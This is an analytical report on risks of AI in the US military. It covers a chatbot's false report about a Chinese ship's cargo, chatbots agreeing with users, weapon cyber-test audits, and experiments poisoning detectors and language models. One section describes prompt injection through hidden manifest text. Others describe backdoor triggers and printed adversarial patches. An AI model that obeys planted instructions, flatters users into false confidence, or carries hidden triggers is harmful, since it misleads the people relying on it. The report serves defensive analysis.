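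People were involved at every stage, but people are poor at checking fluent text on subjects they don't know. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* describes an experiment in which non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from real expertise. Defense One (2026) reports two studies from early that year. Wharton researchers found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. A Princeton paper found that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gives people false confidence. If the analyst already suspected the ship, the chatbot might therefore have agreed where a sceptical colleague would have objected. How the analyst worded the question is unknown.

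The working conditions that CNN's sources describe would make this worse. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, which relays their accounts, some officials said the technology was adding to the pressure to produce intelligence faster, and several sources said younger analysts trusted the tools too readily. Different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying the output. Only one source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, so the public evidence doesn't show how common they are.

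Even rare errors would matter at the scale the Pentagon plans. According to Ynet, its AI strategy of January 2026 aims to make these tools available to roughly three million military and civilian staff. If one in a hundred of them asked for one factual assessment a day, and one answer in a thousand contained a serious mistake, the tools would make 30 serious mistakes a day. A second analyst would not catch all of them, because two analysts using the same model may get the same wrong answer, and a commander could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products, which makes such shared errors more likely.

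Thorne argues that the people in this case merely passed the error along. That is true of the analyst and of those who first acted on the report, but people also stopped the operation. Townhall draws the opposite lesson, that human judgement is indispensable. The officials who caught the mistake did so because, unlike the others, they examined the work that had produced the report. They also had more time than the Patriot crews, who had about a minute. The reason they looked is not public, so it is hard to say whether a regular check worked or the military was lucky.

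Thorne wants AI output to be clearly labeled and checked against independent sources before anyone acts on it. The check is the stronger proposal, since readers will learn to ignore the label when most reports carry one. A link from each important claim to its supporting document would be more useful than a label, because a claim that came only from the model would have no document to link to.

### Hostile text in a source document

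An adversary could deliberately cause a similar error through prompt injection, which means putting text in material that a language model will read so that the model follows it as an instruction. This works because the model receives the user's request and the documents it is meant to analyse as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to follow the user and treat documents only as information, but cleverly worded text can sometimes override this training.

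For example, a smuggler could add a line to a manifest in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system to describe the cargo as farm machinery. A person looking at the page would see nothing unusual, but software that extracts the text would pass the line to the model. Someone who wanted to provoke a clash could instead plant text that made harmless cargo look like nuclear equipment. The attacker only needs to get a document in front of the model, not break into a military network or alter the model's training data.

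Attackers can most easily plant instructions in public material, since anyone can publish a web page. If a chatbot combines public pages with secret intercepts, a stranger's text could therefore influence a conclusion that readers attribute to the intercepts. The danger grows if the model can also send messages or search other databases. Software can strip out hidden text, and designers can require a person's approval before the model acts, but neither measure stops the model from following an instruction written in visible text.

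*US Military Reportedly Used Claude AI*, a blog post by the security company Xcitium, notes that the OWASP Foundation, which publishes guidance on software security, lists prompt injection among the main risks for applications built on language models. There appears to be no publicly documented prompt injection attack on a military system, although armed forces would have good reason to keep one secret. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that prompt injection caused the false report about the ship. Investigators could check the documents the chatbot had read, where any planted instruction would normally remain.

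### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who judges reliability

Within a few weeks of the incident, which CNN dates only to the spring, the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic argued that frontier models, the most capable ones available, are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It wanted guardrails that would explicitly rule out this use and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. The argument about weapons could stop applying if the models became reliable enough.

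The Pentagon answered that it would use the AI lawfully and would accept no further limits from the company, as Fortune (2026) reported in March. President Donald Trump then ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using its models for military work. The armed forces nevertheless kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

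The Pentagon's answer concerns legality and control. It does not rebut the point about reliability, because a lawful weapon can still be unreliable. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does require testing, and the Pentagon can reasonably object to a supplier deciding what an army may do with equipment it has bought. But a developer may know how its model fails before any customer does, and a test designed for missiles may not reveal those failures.

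Neither side's rule would have prevented the incident. Anthropic's restriction applied to weapons that attack without human approval, and the Pentagon's directive applies to weapon systems. The chatbot was not a weapon, and people decided to intercept the ship.

The incident should also not be read as a failure of Claude. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI on the battlefield*, Fortune reported that Claude had until recently been the only model authorised in classified settings, but by early March the Pentagon had turned to OpenAI. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* also mentions a reported February deal to use Grok, a rival chatbot. After CNN's story appeared in September, Engadget described Anthropic as having been "briefly banned", which suggests that the ban has ended, though the terms are unclear.

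## US weapon systems under cyber test, from the 2018 audit to the 2025 Army memo

An intruder who got into a weapon's software could deliberately cause harm similar to the Patriot accidents or the false report about the Chinese ship. No enemy caused those accidents or, as far as anyone knows, the false report. Most public evidence on how easily an intruder could do this to American weapons comes from Pentagon test teams, who attack systems with permission and report how far they got. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviews years of their work. GAO is the congressional watchdog that investigated the Patriot in 1992, under an earlier name. In September 2025 an Army official described some of the same basic weaknesses in a new command network.

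### What the auditors examined

The audit covers major acquisition programmes, then defined as those expected to cost more than $480 million to develop or $2.79 billion to buy. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on the ones it had at the time. GAO's auditors read test reports from 2012 to 2017 on a selection of programmes, including at least one from each service, and interviewed officials from nine programme offices and the military's test organisations. They did not attack any weapons themselves.

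A test team starts by learning about the system and scanning it for weaknesses. Once it has some access, such as an ordinary user's account, it tries to expand that access until it controls part or all of the system. The testers may play a remote attacker, an insider with an account, or a "near-sider", who has physical access but no account, such as a visitor touring a ship. They also record whether the operators notice the attack, stop it and restore the system. If nobody notices the attack, the testers tell the operators about it and watch how they respond.

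GAO found that nearly all the major programmes that went through operational tests in those years had mission-critical vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could threaten the weapon's mission. It doesn't give the exact number and, for secrecy, names no weapon. The tested weapons were in the later stages of development, so engineers could still fix the flaws before the weapons reached troops. The finding therefore doesn't show that hackers could take over nearly every weapon in service. Older weapons may be no safer, though. Experts and officials told GAO that until about 2014 the Pentagon had concentrated on protecting its office networks and paid little attention to weapons.

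### An hour, nine seconds and one flaw in twenty

People usually cite three figures from the audit. GAO does report all of them, but each describes a single test of an unnamed system.

In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. GAO does not say whether they worked remotely or had physical access, which greatly affects how easily an enemy could do the same. Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or near-siders.

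Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a few hours or days hardly matter to a determined enemy who could spend months or years on a break-in. GAO still cited the time, but only to show how easy the task had been. GAO's evidence on careless habits is more useful. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software with the factory password unchanged, so the testers looked it up online.

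One team found that a programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and used the remaining flaws to take control of the system. Programme officials said they had found a solution but blamed contractor error for the failure to implement it. This is the most worrying of the three figures because the officials already knew about the flaws. The clock error at Dhahran was also a known fault, and its correction had not reached the battery.

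Once inside, one team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens and could manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. GAO describes no test in which a team fired a weapon or gave it a new target, though it left out details that might have identified a system. An attacker who only wants to disable a weapon may need much less skill. In some tests, just scanning the system shut down parts of it, and the testers had to stop one test for safety reasons.

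### Operators who did not notice

One test team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks. Another made no attempt to hide and still went unnoticed. A third rebooted the system, briefly disabling the weapon, but the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

On one system, the intrusion alarm correctly flagged the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. In several tests, the logs (automatic records of activity) contained evidence of the attack, but the operators had not reviewed them. Unreliable software therefore makes intrusions harder to detect. If a weapon already crashes every week, investigators need good logs to tell whether a crash was caused by a malfunction or an intrusion.

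Some programme officials told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more access and design information than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, replied that real attackers don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information helps testers imitate a skilled opponent in a short test.

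The tests were also less demanding than they should have been in some respects. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Another could not test the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon system depended on it. The teams mostly used basic to moderate techniques and did not look for counterfeit parts. A well-funded state could probably do more than the test teams did, but a small group without inside information might do less.

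### Ways into a weapon that is not on the internet

Several officials thought their weapons were safer than other systems because the weapons typically had no direct internet connection. The lack of a connection does keep out many attackers, but malicious software can still enter during maintenance, as Scharre warned. GAO lists compact discs and USB devices among the ways in. A maintenance laptop that picks up malicious software in an office could pass it to every vehicle it services. A software update that someone has altered at the developer's is riskier still, because the weapon's own crew will install it.

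Many weapons also share networks with less protected systems, such as those for logistics and personnel, and some connect to contractors' networks. GAO illustrates the danger with the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target, in which hackers first got in through a refrigeration and air-conditioning subcontractor. Target's payment system had no direct internet connection, but it shared a network with a system the hackers could reach, and they stole data on 41 million customers.

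Suppliers can introduce weaknesses without meaning to. Weapons contain commercial and open-source software, along with any flaws in it. Many also contain industrial control systems, which run equipment such as a ship's engines and fire suppression. Manufacturers originally designed these control systems for trusted environments, often without security features, and programme offices may not know which ones their weapons contain.

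These problems get worse as weapons age. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. The caution is reasonable, since a faulty patch could bring down an aircraft. Some weapons can be patched only at particular bases. A new weapon that relies on an old one can also inherit its weaknesses, and secrecy may prevent the new weapon's engineers from learning about them. Officials from one programme whose system connects to many others told GAO that they had no information on those other systems' vulnerabilities.

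### The Army's new command network

Fortune (2016) reported that the Pentagon's test office had again found vulnerabilities in WIN-T, an earlier Army communications network, and had warned of a risk to the entire defence network because so many systems were interconnected.

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data. It is not a weapon, but artillery crews and commanders act on what it shows them. If an intruder moved a friendly unit's symbol on the map, a crew might fire at its own side without any fault in the gun. According to Defense News' *Anduril wins $100M deal to build US Army’s next-gen C2 ecosystem* (2025), in July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, a $99.6 million contract for a prototype. The team included the data analysis company Palantir.

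Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, assessed the prototype in an internal memo on 5 September. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes his main complaint: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". The Army also could not verify that the software was secure. He concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy would gain lasting, undetectable access.

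The memo identified three weaknesses that reinforce one another. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties, so one stolen account could expose everything. The system kept no log of users' actions, so nobody could trace the thief. It also hosted outside companies' applications that had not passed an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Some of these may turn out to be harmless or impossible to exploit.

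Even so, each added application raises the risk of a breach. If each of 40 applications independently has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If every application can reach all the data, an attacker who gets into any one of them can reach it too.

Chiulli also blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight, as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

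### The replies and the fixes

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's supervisor, the Army's chief information officer Leonel Garciga, said the assessment had helped the Army to rank and reduce the risks. Collins (2025) reported on 2 October that the Army had identified and resolved them.

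The timing partly supports Anduril's point. Chiulli wrote the memo only about seven weeks after the Army announced the contract, and the purpose of reviewing a prototype is to find flaws. But access control and logging are easier to design in at the start than to add later, and soldiers were already using this prototype with real guns. In a 30 September article, Anduril said soldiers had fired 26 live howitzer missions with the system in an exercise. Palantir's reply covers less than it seems to, because secure software from one company does not protect a network from another company's flawed application.

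The Army has since expanded the programme quickly. In December 2025 Congress was considering withholding half the programme's funding until there was enough proof that the system worked (The Washington Times, 2025). By June 2026 the Army was moving from prototypes to delivery, with Anduril in charge of the shared data layer and Palantir still a partner (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). The Army has requested $4 billion for the 2027 fiscal year.

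Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes the system after a large exercise in California that summer, when it combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. The table compares the memo with the measures officials described to Axios.

| Weakness in September 2025 | Measures described in August 2026 | Questions still open in that account |
|---|---|---|
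| Any user could open all applications and data | Soldiers log in once, with layered security controls in the background | Does each user now see only what their clearance and duties allow? |
| No log of users' actions | Monitoring tools noticed one application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically | Does the system also record what people do? |
| Unassessed outside applications | Every application undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entry | How many of the flagged flaws were real, and how many remain? |

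The isolated application is the best evidence of progress, because it shows a defence working during a test. Axios does not report whether an attacker had compromised the application. Some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. Because these maps don't depend on the network, they would be just as useful if an intruder falsified the data.

### Who checks the claims

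Nearly all the evidence for the fixes comes from the Army and its suppliers. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees realistic tests of new weapons, is the obvious independent judge and has recently reported some progress. In the 2022 fiscal year, the office made 49 cyber assessments of military commands and services. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* concludes that even partial use of "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting everyone already inside, helps when well-trained defenders apply it. But the office lacked the staff and resources to imitate attacks by hostile states properly. A year later, DOT&E reported that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio had caused critical disruptions to missions.

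Other reviews found gaps in how the Pentagon tracks such risks. The DoD Inspector General (2024) examined a programme for missile-warning satellites and recommended that the Pentagon record which software risks a programme accepts without fixing them. The responsible officials did not comment, so the recommendation remained unresolved. In June 2025, GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that two of 24 business computing programmes had no strategy for reducing cyber threats. This shows that basic planning was still missing in places, but it is little evidence about weapons because the programmes run office systems.

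DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) favours merging tests by contractors, developers and the military so that weapons reach troops sooner. This could expose cyber flaws while they are still cheap to fix. It could also make the test office more dependent on data from the companies whose products it judges, and the office has fewer people to guard against that. A June 2026 GAO report, as summarised by Legis1, found that staff cuts had limited the office's capacity to oversee tests across the 173 weapon programmes on its 2025 list. None of these reviews repeats the 2018 audit, so they cannot show how many weapons still have the flaws GAO described.

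### What AI changes for an attacker

Between 2012 and 2017, test teams broke into weapons with simple tools, so the easiest attacks never required AI. AI could reduce the work involved in harder ones, which need scarce experts to study a system for months and combine several small flaws into a serious attack.

Governments and AI developers already look for this ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the cyber capabilities of leading models. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework sets a "Critical" level for cyber capability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Good results on general cyber tests would not show that a model could break into a weapon.

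Even a model that usually fails could help an attacker who can try again. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 40%. At 30% per attempt, it would be about 97%. These figures illustrate the effect of repetition and do not predict the outcome of an attack on a military network, where defenders may notice the first failed attempt. An attacker would still need information about secret designs and, for an isolated weapon, someone to carry the malicious software in. NGC2 would probably be an easier target for such a model than a missile, because it is more like a large company's network.

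AI also shortens the time an attacker needs to turn a published patch into an attack on systems that have not installed it. Suppose this takes 30 days without AI and one day with it. A system that installs patches after 21 days goes from no exposure to 20 days, while a weapon that needs 120 days, already exposed for 90, is exposed for 119. Faster attacks therefore remove much of the benefit of prompt patching. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws sooner, but they gain less if they still need months to test each patch.

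Putting AI inside a weapon gives intruders something new to attack. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) point out that an intruder could slow a model down, reduce its accuracy or flood its users with false positives. They think that for an attacker who already has access, such tampering is often more practical than calculating inputs that deceive the model. A model can also let attackers in, because developers often start from one that someone else has trained. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, and loading one could run an attacker's code.

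Smith and Ingram recommend digital signatures, which show whether anyone has altered a file since its maker approved it, and testing outside models in isolation before connecting them to anything else. Signing only the model would not protect the settings around it. An intruder could make a drone ignore many real tanks by raising its threshold from 0.85 to 0.95, without changing the model file.

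## Experiments in poisoning and deceiving military target recognition

An attacker can make a target recognition model err without breaking into the weapon that carries it, either by poisoning the model's training data or by giving it deceptive inputs once it is in use, which is called an evasion attack. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists these as two of eleven types of attack. They need different defences, because checking the training data does not stop an evasion attack such as a printed patch that first appears on the battlefield.

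Most public experiments in poisoning or deceiving image recognition use photographs of everyday scenes. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few on military vehicles, run at the Dutch research organisation TNO. The team tried to plant a backdoor in a model that recognises tanks and trucks, then built a program to find the poisoned images.

### How a backdoor forms

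Training adjusts a model to match the labels in its training data, even when some of them are false. Suppose a training set has 9,900 correctly labelled pictures of tanks, and an attacker adds 100 in which the tank carries a small painted symbol and the label reads "truck". A model that ignores the symbol fails to match those 100 labels, so training pushes it towards the rule "tank, unless the symbol is there", which matches all 10,000. The symbol is the trigger, and the learned link between the symbol and the wrong label is the backdoor.

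The army then tests the model on pictures of ordinary tanks. None of them carries the symbol, so the model scores as well as one that nobody has tampered with. Testers would find the backdoor only if their test pictures included the symbol.

The attacker first has to get bad examples into the training set. One way is to break into the network where an army or its contractor stores the data. An easier way is to plant the examples in public data. Liezenga and colleagues point out that military developers increasingly use open datasets, because relying only on their own data is very slow and sometimes impossible. If an army retrains its models on battlefield footage, the enemy can also get images into the training set by painting its own vehicles, although it does not control how those images are labelled.

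Researchers measure such an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 200 test pictures of cars and tanks carry the trigger and the model labels 60 of them as trucks, the success rate is 30%. This rate means little unless it is compared with the model's errors on the same pictures without the trigger. If the model labels 50 of those as trucks, the trigger has added only 10 errors, or 5 percentage points.

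Detection rate measures how well a defence catches poisoned images. If a scanner flags 90 out of 100 poisoned images, its detection rate is 90%. If it also flags 20 out of 400 clean images, its false alarm rate is 5%.

### The attack on a tank and truck detector

The TNO researchers found no large public collection of military images, so they made a small one from pictures online. Their dataset, MilCivVeh, has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. Most of the pictures were taken from the ground and the vehicles appear large in them, whereas drone images would usually show vehicles from above and at a smaller size.

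TNO adapted an attack from *BadDet* (2022), an early study of backdoors in object detectors, which are models that locate and classify objects in a picture. *BadDet* describes four attacks, including one in which a trigger near a person makes that person disappear from the detector's output. TNO used another, global misclassification, in which a trigger anywhere in the picture is meant to make the detector assign the objects in it to a class the attacker chooses, in this case military truck. In a weapon, a successful attack of this kind could cause false positives by making the detector label civilian cars as military trucks.

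The original attack put a 49-by-49-pixel patch in the corner of 30% of the training images and changed their labels. It succeeded 48.5% of the time on one standard collection of everyday photographs and 75.7% on another. TNO used a more colourful patch and made it slightly transparent, partly to imitate changes in lighting. The team tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across, and poisoned 20% to 40% of the images. It then further trained two existing detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on these images.

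The table gives the range of results across the nine patch sizes. The F1 score measures accuracy on clean images. It combines the share of the detector's answers that are right with the share of real objects it finds, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | Not applicable | 94.2% |
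| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1% |
| YOLOv10 | None | Not applicable | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7% |

A good backdoor would leave the ordinary test score almost unchanged, but this attack reached a high success rate only when it also made the detector noticeably less accurate. With 40% of the images poisoned, the F1 score fell by 18 to 32 points. A developer who tested the detector on a few hundred correctly labelled pictures would notice the drop, and anyone who looked through the training data would soon find tanks labelled as trucks.

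It is also doubtful that the patch had any effect. The detectors often mistook other objects for military trucks in clean images too, at a rate similar to or higher than the attack success rate. Bad labels alone would produce this, because a model trained on many cars and tanks labelled "truck" learns to classify cars and tanks as trucks often, with or without a patch. The attack success rate also did not rise or fall steadily with the size of the patch.

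Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military detectors are vulnerable to the attack, but that the wrong labels rather than the patch seem to cause the errors. Their experiment supports the second claim better than the first. It shows that someone who can corrupt a third of the labels can sabotage a detector, but it does not show a working backdoor.

TNO did not produce a well-hidden backdoor, but other researchers have since shown with everyday photographs that one is possible in an object detector. In *BadDet+* (2026), a trigger made objects disappear from the output of three detectors in about 97% to 98% of cases. Accuracy on clean images, measured on a different scale from the F1 score, fell only from 39.2 to 38.0 for one detector and from 37.0 to 36.1 for another. These small losses could easily pass for normal variation between training runs. The third detector's accuracy fell further,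 from 50.4 to 44.4.

A trigger painted on a real vehicle would also have to work from many directions, which is one of the criteria *DETOUR* (2026) uses to compare backdoor attacks on detectors. But Liezenga and colleagues warn that attacks on simpler image classifiers already succeed with fewer poisoned pictures and without changing any labels. If someone adapted these attacks to object detectors, inspecting the labels would no longer help detect the poisoning.

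### Finding the poisoned images

TNO's defence, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. TNO trained the autoencoder on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well and strange patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error in every square of 25 by 25 pixels and flags the image if the highest error is unusually high compared with the errors in a set of clean images. The clean set can be small enough for a person to check by hand. For MilCivVeh, 99 images were enough.

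The researchers scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. This score does not depend on where the user sets the threshold for flagging an image. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

| Method | COCO (everyday photographs) | VOC2007 (everyday photographs) | MilCivVeh |
|---|---|---|---|
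| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| PAD, which locates patches | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM, from factory inspection | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |
| TRACE, which examines the trained model | 0.924 | 0.939 | Not tested |

The figures for TRACE come from its own developers. Three more methods from factory inspection did no better than guessing on COCO. They look for flaws in products that should all be alike, so they are poorly suited to photographs in which every scene is different.

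AutoDetect did well with patches of about 25 pixels or more but missed smaller ones. On COCO, its score fell to 0.527 for patches 15 pixels across and 0.503 for those of 10 pixels. The researchers question whether patches this small can affect a detector. But with 30% of the images poisoned, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of any size against YOLOv10, at 39.4%. Since the patch may have had no effect in any of these runs, the data don't show whether such small patches work. AutoDetect was also worse at detecting a picture of a banana than the other patches, and an attacker who knew about the defence would choose a patch like that.

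Half of the images in these tests were poisoned, far more than a careful attacker would need if the newest attacks work as well on military data. Suppose 250 of 100,000 training images are poisoned, and a scanner catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag about 238 poisoned images and 4,988 clean ones, so only about one flagged image in 22 would be poisoned. Staff would still find it much easier to check about 5,200 images than all 100,000. TNO did not test whether removing the flagged images and retraining would repair a poisoned detector.

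### The 250-document result for language models

A month after *AutoDetect*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a language model by poisoning a tiny share of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

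Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

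Much of the difference between this result and the TNO experiment, where poisoning 20% of the images achieved little, comes from the size of the datasets. MilCivVeh is so small that 20% of it is fewer than 300 images, about as many as the 250 documents. TNO never tried a few hundred poisoned images among 100,000 clean ones, so its results don't show that an attacker would have to poison 30% of a large military dataset.

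But the figure of 250 does not apply to target recognition either. A trigger phrase is the same characters every time, while a patch looks different in each photograph as the light, distance and angle change. Each poisoned document also gives the model many chances to learn, because the model must predict every token of the gibberish. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, whereas a poisoned image in MilCivVeh typically has only one or two wrong labels. The intended behaviour was also about as simple as possible, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents.

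TNO also started with detectors already trained on other pictures, while the 72 language models were trained from scratch. This difference may matter less than it seems. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the further training of two finished language models, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

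The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages, in which developers turn a raw model into a helpful and safe assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The attack is more relevant to chatbots like the one that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo than to a drone's camera. Such chatbots are trained on public web pages, where an attacker could place 250 documents without breaking into any computer system.

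### Printed patches, from road signs to car roofs

An evasion attack fools a trained model without altering its training data. To design a patch, an attacker runs a recognition model on many pictures of a vehicle and repeatedly adjusts the patch's colours to lower the model's score. Repeating this over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions produces a pattern that does not depend on a single view. The pattern need not resemble any object, because it exploits combinations of colours and edges to which the model is sensitive.

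*AdvScene* (2026) traces the physical version of these attacks to early studies in which manipulated images still fooled a model after being printed and photographed. Other teams moved on to patches placed in a scene, altered traffic signs, patterned eyeglasses, and clothing that hid its wearer from a person detector. When the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA (2019), launched a programme on the subject, it used the well-known example of a stop sign that a model for self-driving cars read as a 45 mph speed limit.

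In recent close-range tests, patches worked but weakened quickly with distance. For *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), researchers photographed 30 patches with a phone from up to 9 metres away. The detector's score for finding objects rose from 60% at the shortest distance to 85% at 9 metres, and brighter light also weakened the patches. In a driving test for *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car approached a pedestrian at about 7 km/h. One small detector missed the person for more than two seconds, from 4 metres away until the point of collision. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested printed square patches 24 centimetres wide. They worked best from straight ahead and less well, though still often, from 30 degrees to either side.

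Tests on aerial views are closer to military target recognition. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patches to fool a detector trained to find cars from above. They compared a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof with strips 3.2 metres long on the ground around the car. In simulation, the strips worked best, cutting the detector's score for the car by about 86%. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better because it stayed visible more consistently, and it cut the score by 66% to 80%. A car that would normally score 0.90 would score between 0.18 and 0.31, low enough to escape detection at most thresholds.

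Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, got a much weaker result with printed decals for vehicle roofs. They designed each decal in simulation, using only colours that their printer could reproduce, and compared it with a control decal of the same size. Most of the apparent success against detectors came from covering part of the roof, since almost any object placed there made the vehicle harder to recognise. The adversarial pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points against detectors, and up to 12 points against some models that classify each pixel separately. An army that wants to hide trucks from drones might therefore get much of the benefit from a plain tarpaulin.

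Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect when they tested printed decals in the real world, but their test was too small to rule one out. The true success rate could have been as high as 13.3%, above the 12.1% the simulation had predicted. For example, a hypothetical attack that works 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing in every trial of a 20-trial test.

### Distance, weather and access to the model

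Attacks that work in a laboratory may fail on a battlefield, and distance is the strongest reason to expect this. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal 2 metres wide was about 36 pixels across. At twice the height, it would be 18 pixels across in the same camera's image, and finer detail would blur into an average colour. An attacker can use a coarser pattern, but that leaves fewer ways to influence the model. The earlier studies that Shrestha and colleagues review are mostly discouraging for attackers. One team found overhead attacks much harder than those at ground level and suggested that earlier work had overstated the threat, although another reported that patches on and near cars worked outdoors.

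Weather and movement add to the difficulty. Woo and Lee simulated bad weather while designing their patches, but this did not reliably help and sometimes made the patches worse. *VFACamou* (2026) describes camouflage clothing designed to hide soldiers from a moving drone, and reports that it greatly reduced detection by eight detectors despite changes in distance and angle. This result directly addresses the problem of movement, but other teams would need to repeat the test under conditions that the clothing's designers did not choose.

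An attacker's printed colour pattern may be invisible to the thermal cameras that drones use at night, because these cameras record the heat an object gives off. *AdvDyn* (2026) explains that patterns made of warm and cold areas lose their sharp edges and drift as temperatures change. It proposes a surface that can change how strongly it gives off heat, which would be far more complicated than a sheet of printed vinyl.

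The success of an attack depends as much on access to the detector as on physical conditions. Woo and Lee assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, including its internal values. A real attacker would rarely know this much about an enemy weapon, and a patch designed for one model often works badly on another. Attackers can still gain some access, since soldiers can recover a drone that crashed without exploding. If its makers started from a public model, the attacker can practise on that model.

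Whether a patch protects a vehicle also depends on how the weapon combines video frames. Suppose a patch cuts the chance that a drone recognises a tank in one frame from 95% to 30%. If a single recognition is enough to start an attack, the drone will still attack within ten frames about 97% of the time, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. If the software requires at least five recognitions in ten frames, the chance of an attack drops to about 15%. The stricter rule reduces false positives but makes hiding easier. These calculations treat the frames as independent, but neighbouring frames look alike, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

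The driving test looks less impressive by this measure. A car at 7 km/h takes about two seconds to cover the last 4 metres, but a drone diving at 100 km/h takes about 0.14 seconds and has selected its target long before that point.

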